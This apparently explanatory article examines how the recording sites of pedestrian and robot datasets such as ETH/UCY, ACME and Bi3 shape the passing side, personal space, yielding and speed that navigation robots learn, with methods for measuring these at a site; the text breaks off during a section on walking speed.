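# How the place where data was recorded shapes the courtesy of robots that move among pedestrians

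## What courtesy on a walkway consists of and how a robot learns it

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics that deals with machines moving among people, such as delivery robots on pavements, guides in museums and carriers of medicine in hospitals. Much of its difficulty already appears when one robot and one pedestrian meet head-on in a corridor. They can pass if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left, but if one goes right and the other left, they end up face to face again. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes how a robot can itself cause this. The robot fails to predict the walker and moves in a way that surprises them, the walker reacts unpredictably, and the two sway to and fro in what roboticists call the reciprocal dance.

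When two pedestrians walk toward each other, the side to which they move is called the passing side. Neither side is geometrically better. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) compares the choice to driving on the left or the right, where the only good answer is to do what the locals do. If six walkers in ten step to their right, stepping right works in six meetings out of ten and stepping left in four, so newcomers have a reason to learn the majority's habit, which strengthens it. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009) explains side preference this way, as a self-reinforcing convention that can differ between regions. The convention need not match road traffic. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern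 Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) gives the example of London, where cars drive on the left but pedestrian lanes tend to form on the right.

The other parts of courtesy are matters of degree. Personal space is the distance people keep from each other, which varies with direction and setting. Yielding means slowing, stopping or turning aside to let the other party go first. Assertiveness is the extent to which a robot keeps its course and speed and leaves others to avoid it. Courtesy, or politeness, means moving without needlessly delaying, crowding or startling other people or making them step aside. These aims can conflict. For example, a robot that yields by stopping in a doorway still blocks the way.

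Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACME* that self-driving cars can rely on lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws, while a robot on a walkway has to work with informal conventions that people rarely write down, about how close to come to others, which side of the corridor to keep to, and how to yield where space is tight. A law may require a delivery robot to yield to pedestrians, but that doesn't settle how early it should slow down or how much room it should leave. So engineers mostly get the answers from examples of people moving, or from their own idea of how people move.

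### From sensors to movement

A navigation system usually works on two scales. A global planner finds a route through the building or along the street as a series of waypoints, assuming that nothing moves. A local planner then steers from one waypoint to the next among things that do move. Courtesy depends mostly on the local planner, which runs in a short cycle.

Cameras and laser scanners first locate the people nearby. A motion predictor then forecasts where each of them will be over the next few seconds. In the system that Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, built, the predictor takes the last 3.2 seconds of movement and forecasts the next 4.8, in steps of 0.4 seconds. The planner compares 2,000 candidate movements against that forecast and gives each a cost:

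J = a₁ × (distance to the goal, squared) + a₂ × (intrusion into personal space) + a₃ × (leaving the permitted area)

The robot starts on a movement with a low total cost, then repeats the whole cycle a fraction of a second later with updated positions. Engineers choose the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃. Raising a₁ relative to a₂ makes the same robot more assertive, even with the same forecast. A robot's courtesy therefore depends on both the predictor and the weights.

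Researchers grade predictors by two measures of error, both in metres. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over the whole forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the forecast's last moment. Accuracy in metres is only loosely related to courtesy. In a corridor two metres wide, a forecast can be off by less than a metre and still put the walker on the wrong side, and the robot needs the correct side to choose where to pass.

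Some robots lack these separate parts. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods for generating local movement into planning of the kind just described, methods that compute attractive and repulsive forces on the robot, and learned models that turn observations directly into velocity commands. Such a learned model may have no separate forecast to inspect and no weight that represents personal space.

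### Three ways a place gets into a robot

A recording site is where researchers filmed or tracked pedestrians, or a robot, to make a dataset. A robot can acquire the habits of that place in three ways.

A robot can learn courtesy from recordings of pedestrians. Researchers mount a camera above a street or a hall and extract a trajectory dataset, a record of people's positions over time, from which a predictor learns what walkers tend to do next. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Bi3* that such predictors succeed to the extent that their training data resembles what the robot meets in use. Researchers can also use recordings to set the parameters of a hand-written model. The best known is the social force model, in which walkers accelerate towards their goals and are pushed away from each other and from obstacles. In the version by Moussaïd and colleagues, a single small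 number biases the side to which walkers evade each other, with positive values for a preference for the right and negative values for the left. An engineer can find and change the passing side of a whole region in that one parameter, whereas in a neural network the same habit is spread over many thousands of weights.

A model that predicts how pedestrians will move can also choose the robot's path. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) describes a model that learns from pedestrian recordings how everyone in a crowd moves together. The model treats the robot as another member of the crowd and sends it along the path it predicts for that member, so the robot adopts the habits of the recorded pedestrians.

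In imitation learning, a robot learns from a person's demonstrations. The demonstrator may drive the robot by remote control (teleoperation), as in the SCAND dataset, or walk the route wearing sensors, as in MuSoHu. The recording site shapes the data through both the bystanders and the demonstrator, who has personal habits and perhaps opinions about how much room a robot should get. The demonstrator's instructions also matter. Marpally and colleagues gave their operators a short list of phrases for the robot to speak, including "Excuse Me" and "Please Give Way", so a robot trained on those recordings learns partly from the people who wrote the list.

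The remaining method, reinforcement learning, needs no recordings. The robot practises by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward, and the designers choose both the reward and the behaviour of the simulated people. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) produced right-hand passing by subtracting a small penalty whenever an oncoming walker was on the robot's right. Mirroring the penalty produces left-hand passing. The passing rule is explicit in the penalty, but the behaviour of the simulated crowd is usually harder to see. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) warn that simulated people tend to make way too readily, so that a pushy robot does well among them. A robot trained in such a simulator may have learned manners that match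 those of no real place.

Robots often combine these routes. A robot might use a predictor trained on campus recordings and planner weights that an engineer tuned in the company's car park. The data behind each component can then come from a different place.

### The freezing robot problem and its remedy

A robot moving through a crowd needs some view of local manners, because predicting people well and keeping out of their way is not enough. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) explains why this approach fails, in what is called the freezing robot problem. No forecast is certain, so a careful predictor assigns each walker a region of possible positions, which widens the further ahead it predicts. Two or three people in a wide hall leave plenty of free floor, but with twenty people the regions overlap until they cover everything ahead. Every candidate movement then crosses somebody's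 possible path, so the planner finds none that is safe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours where a person would have walked through.

More accurate forecasts of where people will walk do less to prevent freezing than one would expect. If a row of people walks towards the robot with half a metre between them, the robot has no gap to pass through, even if it knows exactly which paths they would take if it were not there. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) restates the point that perfect forecasts of individuals cannot cure freezing if the system has no model of cooperation between robot and humans. Gaps in a crowd open because people see each other coming and each shifts a little.

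The usual remedy is therefore cooperative collision avoidance: the robot plans on the assumption that people will do part of the avoiding. In probabilistic form, the system scores the robot's path and the crowd's paths together,

p(robot, crowd) = ψ(robot, crowd) × p(robot) × p(crowd)

where p(robot) and p(crowd) express where each would like to go, and ψ is a factor close to zero for any combination of paths that collide and close to one for paths that stay well apart. The best-scoring combination is usually one in which everybody bends slightly. The robot carries out its own share of that plan and counts on the others for theirs.

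Somebody has to specify how large their share is, because the formula does not determine it. One common choice for ψ multiplies together, over all moments of the forecast, the term 1 − exp(−d²/2γ), where d is the distance between robot and person and γ sets how near is too near. Trautman and Patel object that a γ tuned to one dataset assumes a fixed willingness to compromise, which people may not have, and that such tuning can carry over poorly to other settings. They wrote in 2020 that very little was known about what form the cooperation term should take. Their own proposal drops the free parameter and estimates each person's flexibility from the spread of that person's predicted paths. Trautman and Patel acknowledge in the slides to the paper that this spread is the same to the left and to the right, whereas real walkers usually favour a side.

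Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, observes that a planner is overcautious if it underestimates people's cooperation and overaggressive if it overestimates it. A robot trained on recordings from a campus where students step aside early holds its line as it approaches an oncoming walker, because in the recordings the other person moved at about this distance. In a hospital corridor, that person may be a visitor with a walking frame, who does not move. The robot replans several times a second, so it will probably still brake in time, but late and close to the visitor, and its mistake is likely to appear as rudeness well before it causes a collision. A robot trained in the hospital corridor and moved to the campus creeps and stops among students who expected it to keep going.

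Researchers can measure how pedestrians and robots share the task of avoiding each other. Stratton and colleagues used a measure called Responsibility to compare people's behaviour towards robots in Ann Arbor and Toulouse. Responsibility is positive when one party's movement helps to prevent a predicted collision, zero when that party simply carries on or no collision is predicted, and negative when the movement makes the collision more direct. Some cooperative planners assume that robot and human take equal shares, which is a strong assumption to make before anyone has observed how avoidance is shared on the walkway in question.

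### Differences between sites and differences between cultures

A site effect is any difference in behaviour between places, whatever its cause. A cultural difference is a site effect that comes from habits people acquire from those around them and take from one building to the next. Many site effects have nothing to do with culture, so finding that people give way less at one site than at another does not by itself show that the two cultures differ.

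Layout is the most obvious rival explanation. People who would keep two metres apart on a square come within arm's length of each other in a narrow corridor, or in a wide one when it is crowded. The purpose of walking matters too, since commuters hurry along straight lines while museum visitors drift and stop without warning. So does age, and a dataset from a university campus will contain many people in their early twenties. The robots also differed. The Ann Arbor laboratory used a slim machine of 24.5 kilograms and the Toulouse laboratory one of 227 kilograms, twice as wide, and there is little reason to expect people to treat the two alike. Stratton and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the robot's build from the effects of culture or the make-up of the two groups.

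Of the habits described here, the side on which people pass is the most likely to be cultural, since a symmetrical corridor gives nobody a reason to prefer left or right. Distance and yielding are much more likely to be affected by the other causes. Someone who will run a robot on a single walkway may not need to know the cause, because they can observe that walkway and adjust the robot. They do need to know it to predict behaviour at a place nobody has recorded. A cultural habit should reappear in a nearby building, whereas an effect of corridor width should reappear in corridors of similar width, even in other countries.

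Even in a large dataset, it can be hard to separate the effect of place from the effect of the robot. The ACME dataset covers eight sites in five countries, but its Singapore team used a four-legged robot, while its two Japanese teams used a suitcase-shaped one with a person walking beside it. Any comparison of Singapore with Japan therefore also reflects the difference between these setups. Keio University in Japan and Carnegie Mellon University in the United States both used the suitcase-shaped robot, and both are campuses. Comparing those two is closer to a fair test of place, though their corridors and crowds still differ.

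## Finding out where the training data was recorded

An engineer needs to know where a robot's training data was recorded before judging whether its manners suit a walkway. Papers on navigation usually name the dataset without saying where it was recorded. For example, a predictor "trained on ETH/UCY" learned from pedestrians in Zurich and, reportedly, Cyprus, which a newcomer could hardly guess from the name.

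The table lists sixteen datasets that researchers use to predict how pedestrians move or to train robots, and gives each one's year of publication. A track is one unbroken path by one walker, so tracks outnumber people. *PeRoI* (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave a new number to anyone who left the scene and came back. Its data come from two weeks of recording in a plaza, so a student who crossed it every day would be counted many times.

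| Dataset | Place and setting | Duration | Tracks, people or runs | Robot present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCY (2007) | Reportedly Cyprus: a university scene and a scene called Zara | 16.5 min | 786 tracks | No |
| ETH (2009) | Zurich, Switzerland: two outdoor scenes | 25 min | 650 tracks | No |
| Edinburgh (2009) | University of Edinburgh, UK: Informatics Forum | 4 months | over 92,000 tracks | No |
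| ATC (2013) | Osaka, Japan: shopping and business centre | 92 days | not listed | No |
| Stanford Drone (2016) | Stanford University, USA: campus | 5 days | not listed | No |
| JRDB (2021) | Stanford University, USA: indoors and outdoors | about 1 h | about 3,500 tracks | Yes, remotely driven |
| SCAND (2022) | University of Texas at Austin, USA: campus | 8.7 h | 138 runs | Yes, remotely driven |
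| CrowdBot (2022) | Lausanne, Switzerland: outdoors | 1 h to over 3 h | 110 runs | Yes |
| MuSoHu (2023) | George Mason University and the Washington DC area, USA | 20 h | 300 walks by 13 people | No |
| HuRoN (2023) | Three university buildings, probably at UC Berkeley, USA | 75 h | over 4,000 encounters | Yes, autonomous |
| SiT (2023) | South Korea: indoors and outdoors | 9 to over 20 min | 1,861 tracks | Yes, remotely driven |
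| TBD (2024) | Carnegie Mellon University, USA: atrium | 10.4 h | 10,300 tracks | Cart or suitcase with a person |
| THÖR-MAGNI (2025) | Örebro University, Sweden: laboratory | 3.5 h | about 10,000 tracks | Yes |
| PeRoI (2025) | Two outdoor sites, probably in Bonn, Germany | 142 h | 18,669 tracks | Yes, for about one track in six |
| Bi3 (2026) | Laboratories in Ann Arbor, USA, and Toulouse, France | 10.5 h | 74 people | Yes, autonomous |
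| ACME (2026) | Eight sites in five countries | 29.35 h robot, 43.5 h overhead | 72,100 tracks | Yes |

Some of these places are inferences. *SACSoN* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes recording HuRoN in "3 university buildings" and consulting the ethics committee at UC Berkeley, so the buildings are probably there. PeRoI's sites are a path between office buildings and a campus plaza, probably in Bonn, where all its authors work. For JRDB, CrowdBot, SiT and THÖR-MAGNI, the table follows the usual attribution, which a builder should confirm in those datasets' own papers. The comparison tables by Marpally and colleagues and by Stratton and colleagues list types of scene, such as indoor, outdoor or laboratory, but not cities.

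Durations need the same care, because published figures for the same dataset can differ widely. Stratton and colleagues list THÖR-MAGNI at 3.5 hours, while Marpally and colleagues list it at 1,416 minutes, nearly seven times as long. The larger figure would make sense if it adds up the time of several people walking at once. PeRoI's 142 hours may be a similar sum, since they work out at about 27 seconds per track, roughly the time it takes to walk 40 metres. Marpally and colleagues list PeRoI at 67.2 minutes. ATC, which the research institute ATR collected over a year, is listed at both 92 days and 41 days.

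What counts as a "robot" can also differ between recordings. In part of TBD, it was a cart that a person pushed, which Carnegie Mellon chose so that pedestrians would react to it as they would to another walker. Such data may be a poor guide to how people treat an unaccompanied robot.

The sixteen datasets do not represent sixteen independent places, because George Mason, Carnegie Mellon, Michigan and probably Bonn were each the site of both an earlier dataset and ACME recordings. Carnegie Mellon's *TBD Pedestrian Dataset* and the university's ACME recordings also share an ethics protocol. Good results on an earlier dataset and on ACME recordings from the same university therefore do not show that a model works in two cities.

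### The old benchmarks, ETH and UCY

The ETH and UCY datasets together last about 41 minutes, and researchers have used them to compare motion predictors for a decade. ETH has two sequences, which *Deep Context Maps* (2019) reports were recorded around the university ETH Zurich. UCY has three, which *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Based on Social Interactions Learning With Random Weights* (2025) calls Univ, Zara1 and Zara2.

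The Zara sequences reportedly come from Nicosia, Cyprus, which is plausible because the dataset's name is short for University of Cyprus. However, the survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) lists the scenes only as outdoor, so an engineer who needs certainty would have to ask the people who filmed them. The location matters because traffic keeps left in Cyprus and right in Switzerland. Pedestrians don't always follow the road rule, as London shows, but if these do, the benchmark mixes two opposite passing habits without labelling them. The location also matters for robots, since one of the five controllers that Stratton and colleagues ran in Ann Arbor and Toulouse predicted pedestrians' movements with a model trained on the first Zara sequence, which was probably filmed in Cyprus.

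The usual test on these data does not always test a model in a new place. Researchers train the model on four of the five sequences and test it on the fifth, but the five sequences show only four scenes. Both Zara sequences show the same scene, so a model tested on one has already trained on the other. A model tested on either Zurich sequence has also trained on the other, which shows a different scene in the same city.

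Even the reported size of the benchmark varies. *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021) gives 650 tracks for ETH and 200 for UCY, while *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (2023) gives 750 and 786. Papers may also report far more training examples than there are tracks. *Deep Context Maps*, for instance, cuts each track into partly overlapping stretches of 18 frames, which multiplies the examples without adding pedestrians.

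Larger recordings have long been available. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) counts over 92,000 tracks from the overhead camera at Edinburgh, more than ACME holds today, although Marpally and colleagues do not include them among the hand-checked datasets. Researchers still use the old benchmarks mainly so that they can compare their scores with everyone else's. The 2025 paper on random weights tests only on ETH and UCY, where it reports an average displacement error of 0.36 metres, against 0.72 for a model from 2016. It describes ETH as mostly straight walking with few interactions between people. A predictor can therefore score well on much of the benchmark without learning much about how people make way.

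### What ACME adds

Marpally and colleagues set out to widen this base with ACME, which they described in July 2026. Eight teams collected the data, seven on university campuses and one at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo.

Each team took a robot through its site. The operators chose a destination before each run and marked the beginning and end. Those who drove by remote control stayed as far away as they safely could, so that pedestrians would think the robot was driving itself. They discarded stretches where somebody came over to talk to them or the robot malfunctioned. The teams also looked for busy places and times, and every run includes at least one pedestrian. ACME is therefore a good source of difficult encounters, but it would give a poor estimate of how often a robot would have one.

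Seven teams also filmed from overhead. Software followed each pedestrian through the video, and people then checked the tracks, redrew wrong ones and joined broken ones. To convert positions in the image into metres, four of the teams briefly laid a poster-sized printed marker on the ground, and two others measured fixed points such as the corners of floor tiles. The Singapore team held its markers upright and used the robot to help work out the camera positions.

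The totals hide how unevenly the sites contributed. Adding up the figures for each site by country gives:

| Country | Sites | Robot data (hours) | Overhead tracks | Share of tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | National University of Singapore | 6.54 | 31,848 | 44% |
| Japan | Miraikan, Keio University | 8.88 | 26,417 | 37% |
| United States | Carnegie Mellon, Michigan, George Mason | 8.21 | 8,901 | 12% |
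| Germany | Bonn | 2.43 | 4,892 | 7% |
| Spain | Extremadura | 3.29 | none | 0% |

The Spanish team had no overhead camera, so the tracks cover only four of the five countries. A predictor trained on all the tracks would get about four-fifths of its training data from Singapore and Japan, where traffic keeps left. An engineer who wants each country to count equally has to reweight the tracks, and one building for Spain has no local tracks to train on.

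In some of the Bonn recordings, the robot deliberately engaged with pedestrians to provoke a reaction. Marpally and colleagues tagged these runs, and anyone training a robot to be unobtrusive should probably leave them out.

As of the July manuscript, only the journal's reviewers could access the dataset, through a password-protected folder. Marpally and colleagues planned to release it publicly on Hugging Face, under a licence that permits reuse with attribution. A builder should check whether the dataset has been released, and what each site has contributed, before planning around it.

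### What privacy rules remove

Each ACME team followed the rules of its institution's ethics board, so the images differ from site to site. George Mason and Carnegie Mellon did not obscure people. Singapore, Michigan and Keio blurred faces, while Extremadura, Miraikan and Bonn masked whole bodies.

Blurring faces and masking bodies does not affect a predictor that uses only positions, but it removes a good deal of information from a model that learns from camera images. Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* that people use gaze, head movement and posture to show where they intend to go. Blurring a face hides the gaze, and masking the body can also hide a white cane, a phone in the hand or signs of age. To make up for some of the loss, Marpally and colleagues supply outlines and estimated joint positions, which preserve posture but do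 not show whether somebody is looking at the robot.

A further risk is that a model trained on all the images could learn to recognise a European site by its masks, because both European sites masked whole bodies and no American site did. If the model applied the local habits only when it saw masks, it would not apply them on a real street in Bonn, where people would appear unmasked.

### Who is missing

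Privacy is also one reason it is hard to say who is in the data. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of their pedestrians were students and university staff, with a small percentage of older people, but they collected no exact figures because of privacy concerns. The comparison tables by Marpally and colleagues and Stratton and colleagues have columns for the robots and the recording method but none for age or disability. L-CAS, a robotics group in Lincoln, England, recorded in a university building with a canteen and a coffee shop. Its description is one of the few to mention children and people with trolleys, but it does not break down the 935 tracks extracted from the first 19 minutes by group. Bi3 has better information, since its 74 participants filled in demographic questionnaires.

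Processing can remove people the camera recorded. Agrawal and colleagues deleted lingering and circling paths because they wanted walkers with a destination. In ACME, the software labels anyone who averages less than 0.5 metres per second over a short window as stationary, and the analysis of walking speed and passing side leaves out people whose whole track is slower than that. Some people with walking frames move that slowly. Their tracks remain in the files, but a builder who copies the filter will train a robot on data that excludes them.

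The datasets also cover a narrow range of places. Thirteen of the sixteen come wholly or partly from university grounds or research laboratories, and none comes from Africa, South America or Oceania. Campus traffic can differ from traffic elsewhere. Stanford's campus recordings, for example, include skateboarders and golf carts, which are rare in hospital corridors.

Public recordings also rarely show dense crowds. *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* puts most of those made in real places at 0.1 to 0.4 people per square metre. A packed shopping street is far denser, and that is where a robot most depends on others to make way. ATC was recorded in a shopping centre, but an indoor one in a single city.

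### Online video and remotely driven fleets

Public cameras can record pedestrians in places where no robotics laboratory has worked. *Pedestrian Trajectory Dataset of Public European Squares* offers 348,300 tracks from 193 hours of webcam footage, nearly five times as many as ACME, and links them to 39 squares. The main recordings cover four half-hour slots per square in dry weather in June 2024, so a robot that works through a northern winter may meet people who walk differently. The footage also contains no delivery robots, so it doesn't show how pedestrians react to them.

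CityWalker (2025) learns to navigate from online city-walking videos, whose locations are much harder to trace. Marpally and colleagues list CityWalker as 900 minutes of outdoor driving by one remotely controlled robot, but that entry leaves out the web videos. A video's title may name a city, but once thousands of clips go into one training set, a builder cannot tell how much of the robot's behaviour comes from Tokyo and how much from New York unless the developers publish the hours for each city. The person filming also affects what the robot learns. Someone who makes walking videos for an audience probably prefers attractive streets and a steady pace, and may avoid the squeezing past and waiting that a robot needs to learn.

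For remotely driven fleets, such as FrodoBots' small pavement robots, a builder needs to know both where the robots drove and where their drivers sat. A driver may be on another continent and bring habits from home. Drivers also see the street through a camera and a network connection, so when a robot stops early for a pedestrian, the driver may have been polite or may have been waiting for the picture to catch up. To tell which, the builder also needs to know how long the delay was.

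### A provenance checklist

A builder can ask the same few questions about any navigation model. The answers below are for SACSoN, a controller that Hirose and colleagues trained to disturb people as little as possible. It learns to keep each person's predicted path close to the one they would take if the robot stood still.

| Question | Answer for SACSoN |
|---|---|
| Which parts learned from data? | A pedestrian predictor and a camera-based controller. The design extends an earlier system, ExAug, whose data needs its own check. |
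| Where and when did the recording take place? | Five office environments in three university buildings, probably at UC Berkeley, on 24 days. |
| Who walked there? | People in office buildings. Hirose and colleagues say the data lacks complex scenes with groups. |
| What was the robot doing? | A small machine on a Roomba base drove itself. In half the data it had an incentive to approach people. |
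| How much of the data is simulated? | Half of each batch used to train the predictor, from a social force model. |
| Which manners did the designers set by hand? | A personal space of 0.45 metres, and the weights for respecting it and for leaving people's paths undisturbed. |
| Who judged the result? | 17 people from a university campus, 80% of them students. |

The simulated half of the training data matters less than its size suggests. The predictor's mean squared error was 0.0147 with simulated data alone, 0.0084 with the real recordings in which the robot approached people, and 0.0083 with both. Its accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from what people did in those buildings. However, they were reacting to a robot that often came towards them, and may have given it more room than they would give one that didn't approach them.

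For a small robot in a university office building, this is fairly direct evidence. For a hospital, the builder would first have to record patients and visitors, since none of the answers are about them. The builder would also have to reconsider the 0.45 metres, because a walking frame can take up much of that distance in front of its user. The figure is used only during training, so changing it means retraining the controller.

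## Measuring how people at a recording site pass, keep distance and give way

A builder who has tracks from a site, or has filmed the walkway where the robot will work, can measure local manners directly. Four measurements cover most of what a robot needs: the side people pass on, the distance they keep in each direction, their walking speed, and who gives way when two people head for the same spot. All four require ground positions in metres, because a step that spans 50 pixels near the camera spans fewer at the far end of the hall.

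### The moment of closest approach

To measure passing side and distance, a program first has to find when two walkers are nearest to each other. Let dp be the second walker's position minus the first's, and dv the second's velocity minus the first's. If both keep walking straight at a steady speed, the gap between them is smallest after

t* = −(dp·dv) / |dv|²

seconds. Here dp·dv is the dot product: multiply the two sideways components, multiply the two forward components, and add the results. A negative t* means that the two are already moving apart. If they walk in step, like two friends side by side, dv is zero and the formula has no answer, so the program has to skip them.

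Suppose the first walker goes straight ahead at 1.2 metres per second. The second is 8 metres ahead and 0.6 metres to the left, walking in the opposite direction at 1.3 metres per second. Then dp = (−0.6, 8) and dv = (0, −2.5), so t* = 20/6.25 = 3.2 seconds. At that moment the second walker is 0.6 metres to the first one's left. Each has the other on the left, so they pass on the right.

The side is given by the sign of vₓd_y − v_ydₓ, where v is the first walker's velocity and d the gap at t*. A positive value means the other person is on the left. In image coordinates, y usually increases downwards, which reverses the sign, and failing to correct for this makes a right-passing site appear left-passing. Watching a few of the meetings on video is enough to catch the mistake.

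Marpally and colleagues had complete tracks for ACME, so they did not need to predict the closest approach. For every pair of moving pedestrians who came within 4 metres of each other, they found the point where the two were closest and recorded the direction of one relative to the other's heading. The formula is still useful between samples. ACME's tracks in metres give a position every 0.4 seconds, and in that time the two walkers in the example close the gap by a metre. The nearest sample can therefore miss the closest approach by half a metre, which would give a gap of 0.78 metres instead of 0.6 and a direction that is wrong by about 40 degrees.

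The 4-metre rule also includes people who overtake or follow each other. To measure which side people pass on, a builder should keep only pairs with nearly opposite headings. Including the other pairs mostly makes any preference less clear without favouring either side, provided the program counts both walkers' views. When two people meet head-on, each has the other on the same side, but when one overtakes the other, one person's left-side count cancels the other's right-side count.

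### Which side people pass on

In ACME's German and American recordings, people clearly passed on the right. The tendency was strong in the open areas at Bonn and Michigan, and also appeared in the corridors at Michigan, Carnegie Mellon and George Mason. In Singapore and at the Miraikan museum in Tokyo, people tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but this tendency was less clear, and it was weaker still in narrow corridors. Marpally and colleagues conclude that the passing side tends to match the side of the road people drive on.

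The direction of the preference is good evidence of a local habit. Its strength is harder to interpret, because the Asian sites were also the most crowded. In a dense crowd people form lanes, so the nearest person is often in front or behind. Marpally and colleagues found many more such close approaches at Singapore, Miraikan and Keio than elsewhere. People in a Michigan hall might show an equally faint preference if it were as crowded. The narrow-corridor comparison also includes only three sites (Carnegie Mellon, Singapore and Miraikan), and Miraikan is a museum, where visitors drift towards the exhibits.

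Since Marpally and colleagues show these results as charts of direction, a builder who wants a percentage has to count. Suppose that 130 of 200 head-on meetings at a site pass on the right, which is 65%. The usual 95% interval is

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066

or about 58 to 72%. On this reckoning the site has a real preference for the right, though a robot that always steps right would still be wrong in about a third of its meetings.

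The calculation assumes that meetings are independent, but meetings within one crowd are not. If ten students walk through a hall in a line and one woman comes the other way, she chooses a side once and then passes all ten on it. The count goes up by ten, but the evidence is closer to that of a single meeting, so the true interval is wider than the calculated one.

A standard correction divides the number of meetings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of meetings per crowd and ρ measures how alike the meetings within a crowd are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 200 meetings came from 20 crowds, with ten meetings in each, and ρ were 0.3, they would count as about 54 independent meetings, and the interval would widen to roughly 52 to 78%. With ρ at 0.5, the interval would just include 50%, which means no preference.

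The builder can find the interval without guessing ρ. A program draws whole crowds at random from the recording, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as the original, then calculates the share of people who passed on the right. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the shares gives the interval. If the same people cross the hall every day, it is safer to draw whole days than crowds. A builder will usually learn more from recording ten minutes on each of twelve days than from recording two hours on one day.

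### How much room people keep

To measure personal space, Marpally and colleagues averaged the same closest-approach distances separately for each direction around the walker. At Singapore, Miraikan and Michigan, people had less space at their sides in corridors than in open areas. In open areas, the space in front was similar across sites, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. In corridors, it was larger at the American sites and in Singapore, at close to 2.5 metres.

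Marpally and colleagues take the narrower sides to mean that people tolerate less room where space is tight. They warn against attributing much of the difference between sites to culture, because corridors with the same label can differ in width. In ACME, a "narrow" corridor fits one or two people abreast and a "wide" one fits four or five.

Another, simpler explanation for the narrower sides is that the average sideways distance depends on the space available as well as the distance people want. If people crossed a large square in straight lines and ignored each other, those who came within 4 metres would be equally likely to miss each other by any distance from 0 to 4 metres, so the average would be 2 metres. In a corridor 2 metres wide, nobody can be 2 metres to the side of anyone else, so the average drops even if people's tolerance stays the same.

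To test whether people at a site make an effort to keep their distance, a builder can pair each track with tracks from the same place at other times. The people in these false pairs never met, so they cannot have avoided each other. If gaps under 0.8 metres are common in the false pairs but rare between people who were there at the same time, people at the site are making an effort to stay at least 0.8 metres apart.

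The 2.5-metre figure for the front is a poor guide to how near a robot may come to an oncoming person before it should turn aside. Two people who meet head-on are closest when they are side by side, so closest approaches in front come mostly from following someone or crossing behind them.

### Why stated distance is not walking distance

Much of what people say about culture and personal space comes from surveys. In the largest, *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017), Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues questioned 8,943 people at 53 places in 42 countries. Each participant imagined being one of two human figures at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation, answering separately for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person. In Croatia the averages were 109, 90 and 76 centimetres, according to *Do Islanders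 Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?*, a later study that used the same task.

Readers of the survey disagree about how much countries differ. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) stresses the variation and reports that Romanians wanted strangers to stay farthest away. The seating study *Seat Choice in a Crowded Café* says the same results suggest fairly strong agreement about distance from strangers. Individuals within a country also vary. Among the 614 Croatians, the standard deviation of preferred distance from strangers was 29 centimetres, so preferences of 80 and 140 centimetres would both be unremarkable. MinnPost also reports that women and older people preferred more distance, which matters to anyone who plans to use campus recordings in a hospital.

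These figures are distances for conversation and do not show how closely people pass. The participants imagined two people standing still and facing each other, perhaps for minutes. Passing takes about a second, the other person is at one's side, and the walls may leave no choice of distance. People also put up with closer distances than they would ever mark on a form. In the queueing experiments described below, the estimated spacing at a standstill was under half a metre, measured between the centres of neighbouring bodies. A guide robot that stops to talk to visitors could reasonably start from the survey, but a delivery robot that passes them needs recorded tracks of pedestrians.

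### Walking speed and following

Walking speed is the distance between two positions divided by the time between them, after smoothing to remove tracking errors. Marpally and colleagues pooled all these momentary speeds from the pedestrians they counted as moving, so somebody who takes 40 seconds to cross the hall counts twice as much as somebody who takes 20. The pooled average describes the people a robot will see at a given moment, and it will be lower than an average that counts each person once.

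Walking speeds in ACME differed more between sites than between layouts. At Singapore and Miraikan, people walked at similar speeds in open areas, wide corridors and narrow ones. Michigan and Carnegie Mellon each recorded two layouts, and speeds at each site were again similar in both. Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and the general character of a place affect speed more than layout does.

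The evidence that walking speed depends on the type of place is much stronger than the evidence that it depends on culture. Bonn and Singapore were the fast sites, and Marpally and colleagues suggest that this is partly because all of Bonn's recordings and many of Singapore's were outdoors. For the slow sites, Miraikan and Keio, they point to crowding at both and to museum visitors who slow down or stop to look at exhibits. Because one Asian city was among the fastest sites and another among the slowest, a single walking speed for Asia would not be a useful robot setting.

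Controlled experiments remove most of these differences by having people walk in single file around a loop. Nobody can overtake, so each person's speed depends mainly on the space in front. Researchers fit a straight line to the results,

h = a + b × v

where h is the distance to the person ahead, v is the speed, a is the spacing at which people would come to a halt, and b is the extra space they want for each additional metre per second.

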